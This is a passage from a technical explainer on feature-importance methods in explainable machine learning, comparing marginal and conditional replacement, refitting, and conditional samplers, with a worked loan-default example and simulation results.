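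The split extends to every Bregman divergence if we replace the variance with the average divergence of the substituted predictions from their mean. With the KL divergence, the borrower with a missed payment and high debt has a dispersion of 0.065 bits and a displacement of 0.025 bits, which add up to 0.090 bits. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the factor of two fails even globally. Over all borrowers with high debt, dispersion averages 0.065 bits and displacement 0.059 bits, so the average LUCID is 2.1 times the average displacement.

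### Probabilities, log-odds and bits

PredDiff, short for prediction difference analysis, is Blücher and colleagues' version of the 2008 method. For a class c, such as "will default", it compares the model's probability for the class, f_c, with the marginalised prediction m. The relevance of the feature is

log₂ f_c(instance) − log₂ m.

For the class that occurred, this is the loss of the average under log loss. With marginal replacement, the relevance of the missed payment for the class "default" is log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.75 = 0.263 bits, as before. For the class "repaid" it is log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.25 = −1.322 bits. The analyst can choose either class, so the calculation doesn't require a known outcome. When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, Blücher and colleagues use the plain difference between the original and marginalised predictions. The sign of this difference shows whether the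 feature raised or lowered the prediction. If the replacements are conditional, the square of the difference is LUCID's displacement, which loses the sign.

Earlier versions used other scales. The simplest is the difference in probability, 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Covert and colleagues describe Zintgraf and colleagues' version as a difference in log-odds, where the odds of a class are its probability divided by one minus that probability. The odds of default fall from 9 to 3 when the payment record is missing, so the difference is log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = 1.585. This equals the relevance for default minus the relevance for repayment, 0.263 − (−1.322).

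The same change in probability can look very different on the other two scales.

| Probability with the feature | Without it | Probability difference | Information difference (bits) | Log-odds difference (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 4.24 |

The information difference is large when a feature makes a nearly impossible class plausible. The log-odds difference is also large when a feature makes a likely class nearly certain. For example, a rise from 0.84 to 0.99 cuts the total probability of the other classes from 0.16 to 0.01.

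Blücher and colleagues prefer the information difference because of how it treats features that don't interact. By their definition, two features with values a and b do not interact if they are independent of each other within each class. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | a, b) = p(c | a) × p(c | b) × r / p(c), where r = p(a) × p(b) / p(a, b).

Removing the first feature leaves p(c | b), so its information difference is

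log₂ p(c | a, b) − log₂ p(c | b) = log₂ p(c | a) − log₂ p(c) + log₂ r.

The factor p(c | b) has cancelled, so the evidence that the second feature provides about the class no longer appears explicitly in the first feature's score. (Blücher and colleagues do this calculation for Shapley values, where r has a smaller weight.) With raw probabilities nothing cancels, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the probabilities, while the score is a difference between them.

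The argument is good against raw probabilities but weaker against log-odds. Blücher and colleagues accept the term with r as unavoidable, but it depends on the second feature and can be large. Suppose half of all borrowers default, and two warning signs each appear in 80% of those who default and 20% of those who repay, independently within each group. If a borrower shows the second sign, the first raises the probability of default from 0.80 to 0.94, an information difference of 0.23 bits. If the second sign is absent, the first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50, a difference of 1.32 bits. The log-odds difference is 2 bits in both cases, because r is the same for both classes and cancels out.

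Blücher and colleagues report that log-odds fail their test of the joint effect of removing two features. But for a single feature and two classes, log-odds are a better scale than the information difference for comparing the strength of evidence across instances. The information difference has the advantage of relating directly to log loss, and so to the model's accuracy.

### Calibration and zero probabilities

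PredDiff treats the model's outputs as calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, 90% of the cases given a probability of 0.9 have the outcome. Many neural networks are overconfident, and their outputs may stay close to 1 even when a feature is missing. All the relevances are then close to zero.

Blücher and colleagues use temperature scaling to deal with this. A classifier typically computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number T, which an analyst usually chooses to minimise the log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1 but leaves the order of the classes unchanged. With two classes, it divides the log-odds by T. If the loan model needed a T of 2, its predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 would become 0.75 and 0.55, and the relevance of the missed payment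 would fall from 0.263 to 0.206 bits.

Calibration is necessary for PredDiff's interpretation but doesn't guarantee it. A model that gives every borrower the overall default rate is perfectly calibrated, but its output isn't the probability of default given the borrower's features. Blücher and colleagues also point out that the marginalised prediction equals the probability given the remaining features only if the replacements are drawn conditional on those features. With conditional weights, the borrower's marginalised prediction is 0.84 and the relevance is only 0.100 bits. A rescaled model also differs slightly from the model that made the decision, so anyone using it to explain a past decision should disclose the rescaling.

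Zero probabilities are a separate difficulty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Blücher and colleagues replace each probability p with

(N × p + 1) / (N + K)

for a model trained on N cases with K possible classes. This Laplace correction adds one imaginary case per class. With 1,000 training instances and two classes, a probability of 0 becomes about 0.001, while 0.9 only changes to 0.899. The correction also sets a maximum loss of log₂(N + K) bits. With two classes, that is 6.7 bits for a model trained on 100 cases and 13.3 bits for one trained on 10,000. When a relevance depends on a probability that was originally zero, its size therefore mostly reflects the amount of training data, and analysts shouldn't compare it across models with training sets of different sizes.

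### The average score as mutual information

With log loss, conditional replacement and the loss of the average prediction, the expected score of an optimal model is a standard quantity from information theory. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) derive this result in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* for SAGE, a global method that averages changes in loss over many subsets of features. The derivation for removing one feature from the full set takes three steps.

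An optimal model outputs the true probability p(y | z, x) of each outcome given the feature z and the others x. Averaging these probabilities with conditional weights gives p(y | x), the true probability given the other features alone. The score for one instance is therefore

log₂ p(y | z, x) − log₂ p(y | x).

The expected value of −log₂ p(y | x) is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the outcome once the other features are known. Averaging the score over all instances gives

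H(Y | X) − H(Y | Z, X) = I(Y; Z | X).

This is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of information about the outcome that the feature adds to the other features. It is never negative, although individual scores can be. Under squared loss, the corresponding result is the average variance of the optimal prediction when the feature is unknown, which is the Total Sobol Index.

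The model is optimal by construction for the 100 borrowers in the test set, and the conditional mutual information between the missed payment and default is 0.085 bits. The 19 borrowers who had negative scores earlier also have negative scores here. A borrower with a missed payment and high debt scores 0.100 if they defaulted and −0.678 if they repaid. The other combinations of order of averaging and replacement distribution give higher averages for the same feature.

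| Replacement | Average of the losses (bits) | Loss of the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.231 | 0.129 |
| Conditional | 0.163 | 0.085 |

Real models are not optimal, and their errors affect the average score. For any model, the expected log loss is the conditional entropy plus an error term, the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predictions. The average score is therefore the mutual information, plus the error of the marginalised predictions, minus the error of the original ones. If a model has overfitted a feature, the original predictions can have so much more error than the marginalised ones that the average score is negative, even though the feature carries information about the outcome.

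Marginal replacement breaks the connection even for an optimal model, because the averaged predictions are no longer optimal for the remaining features. In the table, this raises the loss of the average from 0.085 to 0.129 bits. Covert and colleagues nevertheless use marginal replacement in their experiments, because sampling from the conditional distribution is difficult. They note that the resulting scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

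## Choosing what replaces the removed feature

Half of all borrowers have missed a payment, but among borrowers with high debt the share is 80%. An analyst who removes the payment record of someone with high debt has to decide whether to weight the substitute values by the 50% figure or the 80% figure, or to use a different method. This choice can change a score tenfold, and researchers disagree about which option is best.

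### Four options

| Option | What the analyst does | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Sets the feature to one chosen value | How does this case compare with the same case at a reference value? |
| Marginal replacement | Draws substitutes from the feature's whole column | How strongly does the model's output respond to this input? |
| Conditional replacement | Draws substitutes that fit the instance's other features | What does the feature add to what the other features already reveal? |
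| Refitting | Trains a new model without the feature | How well could a model predict without this feature? |

Only refitting requires a new model. The other options differ in how they define an absent feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this definition as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods. It matters just as much for a score that removes one feature.

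### Fixed values

The option that takes the least computation is to overwrite the feature with a single value, called a baseline, and run the model once. Image researchers call this occlusion because it covers part of the picture. According to Covert and colleagues, the original occlusion method sets pixels to zero, while LIME's version for images uses a user-chosen default, such as grey. Other baselines in Sarpong and Commey's survey include the feature's mean, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence.

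For the borrower who defaulted with a missed payment and high debt, a baseline of 0 compares their record with a clean one and gives a score of 0.585 bits. But every borrower with a clean record scores exactly zero, because the substitute equals the original. The score is zero even though a clean record lowers the prediction for someone with high debt to 0.6, compared with an average of 0.84 for borrowers with high debt. For the same reason, a black baseline can't show that a black object in a photograph mattered.

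Using the mean doesn't solve the problem, because the mean of x1 is 0.5, a value that no borrower has. The mean of a continuous feature may be an ordinary value overall but impossible for the instance, as the average height of all patients would be for a six-year-old. A baseline works best when it has a meaning outside the model, as a drug dose of zero or a lender's minimum income does.

Some tools average over several substitutes but don't use the feature's observed distribution. Covert and colleagues list one method that draws substitutes uniformly between a feature's lowest and highest values. They also describe LIME's rule for tables, which for a yes/no feature allows only the value the instance doesn't have. For this borrower, that rule would again give 0.585 bits, instead of the 0.292 from marginal replacement.

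### A worked case with two correlated features

The differences are easiest to see in a model that outputs its first feature, f(x1, x2) = x1. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. With squared loss and a prediction reference, the score of x1 is E[(X1′ − x1)²], where X1′ is a random substitute for x1.

This is again a variance plus a squared distance from the mean. Marginal draws have mean 0 and variance 1, so

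marginal score = 1 + x1².

For conditional draws, we need the distribution of X1 when x2 is known. Two standard normal features with correlation ρ satisfy

X1 = ρX2 + √(1 − ρ²) × N,

where N is another standard normal quantity, independent of X2. Fixing X2 at x2 leaves only N random, so the draws have mean ρx2 and variance 1 − ρ². Therefore

conditional score = (1 − ρ²) + (x1 − ρx2)².

These two terms are the dispersion and the displacement. Their averages are equal, so the average conditional score is 2(1 − ρ²).

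For refitting, suppose the model is right and the outcome equals x1 plus noise. The best model that uses only x2 then predicts 0.9x2, and the score is the squared difference between the two models' predictions.

| How x1 is removed | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, −1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value of 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal replacement | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.20 | 3.80 | 0.38 |
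| Refitting on x2 alone | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.19 |

At (1, 1), x1 is close to 0.9, its expected value given x2, so knowing x1 adds little. At (1, −1), x1 is more than four standard deviations from its expected value of −0.9. Conditional replacement gives the second instance 19 times the score of the first. Marginal replacement gives both the same score because it takes no account of x2.

If the correlation ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the model stays the same, the average conditional score falls from 0.38 to 0.04. The average marginal score stays at 2.

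The loan example follows the same pattern. For the borrower who defaulted with a missed payment and high debt, only 20% of the conditional substitutes change x1 to 0, so the average of the losses falls from 0.292 to 0.2 × 0.585 = 0.117 bits. The loss of the average falls from 0.263 to 0.100 bits.

Conditional replacement can also raise a score. For a borrower with high debt and a clean record who repaid, the record scores 1.0 bit with marginal replacement. With conditional replacement, 80% of the substitutes are missed payments, and each raises the loss by 2 bits, so the record scores 1.6 bits. The score is higher because a clean record was unexpected for someone with high debt, and it correctly raised the predicted chance of repayment.

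### The case against marginal replacement

Marginal replacement often creates cases that rarely or never occur. In the example with two normal features, 95% of instances with x2 = 1 have x1 between about 0.05 and 1.75, but 56% of marginal draws of x1 fall outside that range. This is harmless for the formula f = x1, which gives a sensible answer everywhere. But a model fitted to data had few or no training cases in those regions, so its output there is an extrapolation.

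Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; expanded with Zhou in 2021) that such extrapolation makes marginal scores misleading. In their example, a model's features include sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They also show how this can inflate the score of an irrelevant feature. In one simulation, the outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no effect but was strongly correlated with x1. Both features ranged from 0 to 1. A decision tree divides this square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. There are almost no training cases where x1 is high and x2 is low, so a box that covers this corner has to extend to the nearest cases. In some trees, those are cases where both features are low, so the prediction is low, and in others both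 features are high, so the prediction is high. A random forest averages the trees, so its prediction in the corner is in between. Moving a case into the corner by changing only x2 therefore changes the prediction, which makes x2 appear to matter.

When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, predictions differed much more between networks in the empty corners, where the networks had to extrapolate, than near the data.

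A larger simulation had ten features whose true coefficients were known. Five had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Marginal scores for forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear regression, because the error comes from combining correlated features with a flexible model. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model the marginal score depends only on a feature's coefficient and its own spread, so correlation with other features does not affect it.

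*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in the Boston housing data. The model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, predicted held-out prices well. With marginal replacement, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a global score of about 220 in units of squared error. The variance of the prices was 84, so shuffling this column made the predictions much worse than giving every area the average price. Restricting the substitutes to values that fitted the other features reduced the score to 0.72. Marginal replacement of several features at once produced a prediction of about minus one million dollars for an area where houses sold for $8,800.

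The size of the problem depends on the model. The restriction made much less difference for a random forest trained on the same data, which makes sense because a forest averages training outcomes and can't predict a price outside their range. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested several standard types of model on data with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Most did not rely on the irrelevant feature, and the rest relied on it only slightly, at very high correlations. The researchers still recommend conditional samplers for real data, where samples are limited.

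Conditional replacement also introduces errors, because the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a second way of restricting the substitutes, using knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations. With knockoffs, the zoning feature scored 54 instead of 0.72. Both methods aim to respect the dependence between features, so the large gap shows how much a "conditional" score can depend on the sampler.

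### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement with a causal argument. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish these inputs from the attributes of a real object. Debt and missed payments are correlated among real borrowers, but an analyst can enter any combination into the program, and changing the debt field doesn't change the payment field.

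The model's average prediction for borrowers with high debt is 0.84. If the lender picks borrowers at random and changes their debt field to "high", the average is 0.75. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, this second average is E[f | do(x2 = 1)]. The 0.84 reflects both the effect of the debt field and the missed payments that are common among people in debt. Janzing and colleagues conclude that an analyst should draw the removed features from their marginal distribution to isolate the effect of the inputs.

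Their main example has two yes/no features that are always equal and a model that outputs x1. With conditional replacement, x2 receives a nonzero Shapley value even though the model doesn't use it. A score that removes one feature from the full set correctly gives x2 zero, because changing an unused input alone never changes the output. But it also gives x1 zero, even though x1 alone determines the output, because x2 reveals x1 exactly and so x1 can only be replaced with its own value. Marginal replacement gives x1 a score of 0.5 under squared loss and x2 a score of zero.

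The ten-feature simulation has a milder version of this problem. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the conditional importance that each feature should have if the model has learned the true rule. One of the two correlated features has a coefficient of 1 and an importance of 0.033, while an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 has an importance of 0.044. Someone using the conditional scores to compare coefficients would therefore rank these two features in the wrong order.

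Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal replacement gave more accurate Shapley values than conditional replacement. But they defined the correct value as the feature's coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, which is exactly what marginal replacement gives for a linear model. So the experiments illustrate their position but don't test it independently.

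The causal argument shows that marginal replacement describes how the program responds to its inputs, but not whether anyone needs to know how it responds to impossible inputs. The forest in the earlier simulation responds to x2 in the empty corner, so a positive marginal score for x2 describes the forest correctly. But the score misdescribes the rule that produced the data, and it gives little information about the forest's predictions for realistic cases.

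Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give a similar example. They trained a linear model with interactions on data where x2 was almost an exact copy of x1 and neither was related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which nearly cancel on real cases. Shuffling either feature alone stops them from cancelling, so marginal replacement found both features relevant. That result would mislead a scientist who wants to know what predicts the outcome, but it would be useful to an engineer whose two sensors supply x1 and x2, because the predictions will go wrong if one sensor fails.

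Inputs unlike any real case also let a developer conceal what a model uses, by making it behave differently on them.

Neither kind of replacement properly handles cases where one feature causes another. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises marginal Shapley values for leaving out a feature's indirect effects through other features, and conditional ones for reversing cause and effect. Single-feature scores also leave out indirect effects. If missed payments lead to fees and then to high debt, replacing the payment record while keeping the debt fixed captures only its direct effect.

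### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general. Marginal replacement is true to the model because it describes how a particular function uses its inputs. Conditional replacement is true to the data because it also reflects how the features are related. The paper recommends being true to the model for most uses of explanation methods, and being true to the data when the model is only a tool for studying something else.

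They support this with two experiments on Shapley values. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced the top features with their means one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings from marginal replacement. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the test changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, as marginal replacement does. The test is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form drove the decision, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one entry without affecting the others.

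The second experiment used measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes carry similar information, a lasso tends to keep only some of them. Shapley values with conditional replacement identified more of the 40 genes than those with marginal replacement, because conditional replacement also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

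This advantage does not carry over to scores that remove a single feature. A gene that the lasso dropped scores zero under either kind of replacement, and a gene that it kept scores less under conditional replacement if its activity can be predicted from other genes. Removing one gene at a time thus takes credit away from correlated genes, whereas Shapley values spread it among them. Chen and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, which was to fit an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, instead of the lasso. Marginal replacement then found more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional replacement took six hours.

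Single-feature conditional scores can help answer a different question, whether a feature contains information about the outcome that the other features lack. Ewald and colleagues show that it does if the average conditional score with a label reference is not zero. This result holds for the average of the losses, even if the model is poor. If the feature added no information, replacing its value with a conditional draw would leave the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged, so any model would have the same expected loss before and after. The result requires draws from the true conditional distribution, and it applies only to the average score, since individual scores can be positive or negative by chance. A zero average doesn't show that the feature lacks such information, because the model may have failed to use it.

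Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement because it is the only option that follows the rules of probability. This is a good reason to use it when interpreting a score as information, but a weaker one when the aim is to find out what a program does with one of its inputs.

Sometimes the analyst can't query the model and has only a table of cases and predictions. Many different models could have produced the same table. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) argue in *ExplainerPFN* that being true to the data is the only coherent aim in this case.

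Conditional replacement also doesn't make explanations agree across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features play interchangeable roles in the data, any model that gives one a higher conditional Shapley value has an equally accurate counterpart in which the order is reversed. Single-feature scores have the same limitation. If x1 and x2 predict an outcome equally well, one developer's model might output x1 and another's x2. With a correlation of 0.9, the average conditional scores would be 0.38 for x1 and 0 for x2 in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

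People may find marginal replacement easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that draws each removed feature's value independently from its own column as the clearest of the Shapley variants. That version also produces the most unrealistic inputs, so clarity is a poor guide to whether a score suits the question.

Marginal replacement is the safer choice for auditing whether a lender's model uses a prohibited feature, because a conditional score can be close to zero when other features reveal the prohibited one. Conditional replacement is more suitable for a hospital that wants to know whether a blood test adds anything to a patient's other results. When a feature has only a few possible values, an analyst can compute both scores from the same model runs, since only the weights differ. A marginal score far above the conditional one suggests that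 the other features carry much of the same information, that the model behaves erratically away from the data, or both. The analyst can distinguish these explanations by looking at the predictions. In the Boston example, the impossible prices show that the model is extrapolating.

### Refitting without the feature

Refitting the model without the feature avoids both impossible inputs and the need for a conditional sampler. The analyst trains the new model with the same algorithm and settings as the original. A local leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score is the new model's loss on one held-out instance minus the original model's loss on that instance.

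Refitting the model without the feature measures what a developer would lose by never collecting it, but does not directly show how much the existing model depends on it. With enough data, refitting on debt alone would give a score of 0.100 bits for the borrower who defaulted with a missed payment and high debt. This score matches the conditional loss of the average because the original loan model's probabilities are exactly right.

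Refitting and conditional replacement often rank features similarly. Hooker and Mentch compared conditional replacement with three kinds of refitting in their ten-feature simulation, using forests, neural networks and linear models. All four methods ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and all gave less importance to the correlated pair than marginal replacement did. Refitting and marginal replacement can differ greatly on real data. In hourly records of bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by Breiman's shuffling method but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled the column and then retrained the forest. Extrapolation may have inflated the first score, but the second could also be low because a retrained forest can recover much of the same information from the month or the season.

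The main weakness of refitting for local scores is training error. Let p be the original model's prediction, r the best possible prediction without the feature, and e the new model's error for this instance. If e averages zero over repeated training sets, then under squared loss with a prediction reference

E[(p − r − e)²] = (p − r)² + variance of e.

The score is therefore too high on average, and even a useless feature usually scores above zero. In the example with two normal features, the correct refitting score at (1, 1) is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the new model predicts 0.8 instead of 0.9, the score is 0.04, and if it predicts 1.0, the score is zero. An error of 0.1, which might be negligible for most purposes, is as large here as the difference between the two models' predictions that the analyst is trying to measure.

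With a label reference, errors in the original model also affect the score, and it can be too high or too low. Suppose the lender trains the debt-only model on 100 borrowers, of whom 50 have high debt. The estimated default rate for those 50 has a standard error of about 0.05. An estimate of 0.79 would give the borrower a LOCO score of 0.188 bits, and an estimate of 0.89 would give 0.016 bits. Both estimates are ordinary for a sample of this size, but the correct score is 0.100 bits. Averaging over many test instances removes some of the noise from a global score, but not from a local score, which covers only one instance.

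Many training algorithms also involve random choices, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. An analyst can measure this variation by retraining the full model several times with different random seeds and recording how much the prediction for the instance changes. If removing the feature changes the prediction by no more than this, the LOCO score gives no evidence of the feature's effect. Averaging several refitted models reduces the noise but multiplies the computation required. The analyst can also shuffle the feature's column before retraining instead of deleting it, so that both models have the same number of inputs. Hooker and Mentch found that this gave a fairer statistical comparison.

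Keeping the original model does not always give more stable results. In *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025), LOCO and permutation performed almost equally well with models such as linear regression, but permutation was less stable with a kernel support vector machine, where every prediction depends on all the features at once. Ewald and colleagues consider it unclear whether conditional replacement or LOCO is better in practice for finding features that add information. Depending on the data, it may be easier to build a good model of the feature given the other features, which conditional replacement requires, or a good model of the outcome given those same features, which LOCO requires.

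Analysts can also train a surrogate model to reproduce the original model's predictions when some inputs are missing. Covert and colleagues explain that this surrogate approximates the conditional average of the original model's output. Unlike LOCO, it describes the model that made the decision, and one surrogate can cover every feature. It still has training error, and because it gives only the average prediction for each instance, analysts can use it to calculate the loss of that prediction but not the average loss.

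## Estimating the conditional distribution for tabular data

In the loan data, an analyst can find the conditional distribution by counting. For example, 40 of the 50 borrowers with high debt have missed a payment. With thirty features, hardly any two borrowers match on the other twenty-nine, so counting no longer works. The analyst instead fits a conditional sampler, a statistical model that draws plausible values of one feature given the rest. Errors in the sampler carry over into the score.

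### From sampler to score

Wang and colleagues compute LUCID, their average of the losses with a prediction reference, in six steps:

1. Split the data into five parts, called folds.
2. Fit a sampler for the feature on four folds, with the other features as its inputs.
3. For each instance in the remaining fold, draw M substitutes given that instance's other features.
4. Put each substitute into the instance, run the fixed model and compute the loss.
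5. Average the M losses. With a label reference, also subtract the original loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other folds held out.

The folds matter because a flexible sampler can partly memorise its training cases. Its draws for those cases would then fall too close to the actual values, making the scores too low. To explain a new instance, the analyst can fit the sampler once on all the past data.

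This method removes one feature at a time and conditions on all the others, so a model with 30 features needs 30 samplers. Shapley values with conditional replacement need a distribution for every subset of known features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The 30 samplers don't depend on the predictive model, so a lender can keep them when it updates the model.

The sampler must not take the outcome as an input. Ewald and colleagues require a conditional substitute to follow the feature's distribution given the other features, and to be independent of the outcome given those features. A sampler given the outcome would learn that borrowers who defaulted have often missed payments, so its substitutes would contain some of the information the analyst is trying to remove.

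Wang and colleagues use M = 1,000. In the earlier example with two normal features and a correlation of 0.9, the correct score at (1, 1) is 0.20, and 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.009. More draws would reduce the standard error but not the bias from a sampler that draws from the wrong distribution.

### How each kind of sampler works

The simplest samplers predict the feature and add noise. The analyst fits a regression of the feature on the other features and records each case's residual, which is the actual value minus the predicted one. To draw a substitute value, the analyst adds the residual of a randomly chosen case to the prediction for the instance being explained. If the regression predicts 20°C for the hour being explained, and the randomly chosen hour was 3°C warmer than predicted, the substitute is 23°C.

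This method assumes that the residuals have the same distribution everywhere, and it works badly for features that take few values. For a borrower with high debt, the predicted value of x1 is 0.8. A borrower with low debt who has missed a payment has a residual of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Adding the two gives a substitute of 1.6 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues saw this method generate impossible values for the yes/no working-day feature in the bicycle rental data.

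A subgroup sampler replaces a feature's value only with values observed in the data. A decision tree divides the cases into groups in which the feature has a similar distribution, and the sampler draws each case's replacement values from its own group. For the loan data, one split on debt is enough. The method assumes that the feature's distribution is constant within a group. In large groups, the feature still depends somewhat on the other features, and small groups contain few values to draw from.

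Gaussian models treat all the features as jointly normal. The analyst estimates the means, variances and correlations, and a standard formula gives the conditional distribution. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the first has conditional mean ρx2 and variance 1 − ρ². A Gaussian copula converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, then converts the draws back, so the features themselves can be skewed. It still assumes that, on the normal scale, the conditional mean is linear and the conditional spread is constant. Borgonovo and colleagues' method adds residuals on this kind of normal scale, which keeps the substitutes for continuous features within the range of the data.

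An adversarial random forest (ARF) models all the features together. The algorithm makes fake cases by drawing each feature separately from its own column, then trains a forest to distinguish them from real ones. It then draws new fake cases within the forest's leaves, the final groups in each tree, and repeats these steps until the forest can no longer distinguish fake from real. By then the features are roughly independent within each leaf. To replace a feature's value, the software picks a leaf that fits the instance's other features and draws from that feature's distribution in the leaf.

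*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) used ARF substitutes to test whether a feature's importance is zero, and the results depended on leaf size. In simulations with 1,000 instances and ten correlated features, the test flagged irrelevant features slightly too often when the leaves were large, probably because large leaves mix dissimilar cases, which moves the substitutes towards the marginal distribution. With very small leaves, the test was slightly conservative and missed more of the relevant features.

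Wang and colleagues mainly use density regression with Bayesian additive regression trees (DR-BART), a method from Orlandi, Linero and colleagues (2021), in *Density Regression with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*. It models only the conditional distribution that the score needs. For a feature Z and other features x, the model is

Z = m(x, U) + s(x, U) × N,

where U is a hidden random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and N is standard normal. The functions m and s give the centre and the spread, and each combines many small trees that can split on U as well as on x. If a tree splits at U = 0.3, for example, 30% of the draws have one centre and 70% have another. The draws can therefore have two peaks or a long tail, and the shape can change with x.

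Fitting produces thousands of plausible versions of m and s, called posterior draws, rather than a single best one. To get a substitute, the software picks one version at random, draws U, computes the centre and spread, and samples from that normal distribution. For a feature with a few categories, Wang and colleagues use a related tree model that gives each category's probability. An analyst can then weight the model's predictions by these probabilities instead of drawing substitutes at random.

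### Accuracy on five artificial datasets

To test the samplers, Wang and colleagues built five datasets of 5,000 instances for which they could calculate the correct LUCID score of x1:

- Independent: the three features are unrelated, and the model outputs x1 or x2 depending on the sign of x3.
- Correlated: this is the earlier example, where the model outputs x1 and its correlation with x2 is 0.9.
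- Unequal variance: x1 always has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is the absolute value of x2. The model outputs x1.
- Interaction: x1 is centred on 2 if exactly one of x2 and x3 is positive, and on −2 otherwise. The model outputs x1.
- Extreme tail: the variance of x1 is 2 when x2 is positive and 1 otherwise. The model is the earlier one that adds 20 to x1 when x2 is extreme.

Each design was run with 50 random seeds, and none of the samplers was tuned. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated scores and each method's average rank among the seven.

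| Method | Independent | Correlated | Unequal variance | Interaction | Extreme tail | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-BART | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| ARF | 0.119 | 0.004 | 0.66 | 1.29 | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| Subgroups | 0.006 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 78.1 | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| CLIQUE (marginal grid) | 0.001 | 4.57 | 1.99 | 80.3 | 0.25 | 4.6 |
| Marginal permutation | 0.006 | 4.54 | 2.01 | 80.0 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
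| Residuals | 0.556 | 0.011 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 0.88 | 5.2 |
| Residuals on a normal scale | 0.545 | 0.011 | 2.44 | 3.92 | 0.89 | 5.5 |

DR-BART was the most accurate method in three of the five designs and never did badly. Simpler methods were the most accurate in the other two. When the features are independent, the marginal distribution is correct, so modelling a dependence can only add error. The residual methods did worst in that design, probably because the boosted trees that predicted x1 were fitting noise. In the extreme-tail design, a single split on the sign of x2 captures the whole dependence, which suits the subgroup method.

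Subgroups failed on the interaction because trees choose one split at a time. Among cases with x2 above zero, half of the x1 values are centred on 2 and half on −2, and the same holds for cases with x2 below zero. No single split separates the two centres, so a first split would not improve the tree's fit.

Marginal permutation ranked low because it accurately estimated the marginal score, not the conditional one. Even an exact marginal score would differ from the exact conditional score by a mean squared error of 4.55 in the correlated design, 2 in the unequal-variance design and 80 in the interaction design, almost exactly the errors found in the simulations. The experiment therefore shows that marginal replacement is a poor substitute for conditional replacement when features are dependent, but not that an analyst should want the conditional score.

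### When only the spread of a feature changes

In the unequal-variance design, conditional draws of x1 have mean 0 and variance x2². The correct score is the variance of the draws plus the squared distance of x1 from their mean, which equals x2² + x1².

A residual sampler can give the wrong score even when its conditional mean is exact. The predicted value is 0 for every instance, so the residuals are the x1 values from the whole dataset. Their variance is the average of x2², which is 1. The sampler draws from these same residuals for every instance, so the score is x1² + 1.

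| x1 | x2 | Correct score | Score with pooled residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Average over all instances | | 2 | 2 |

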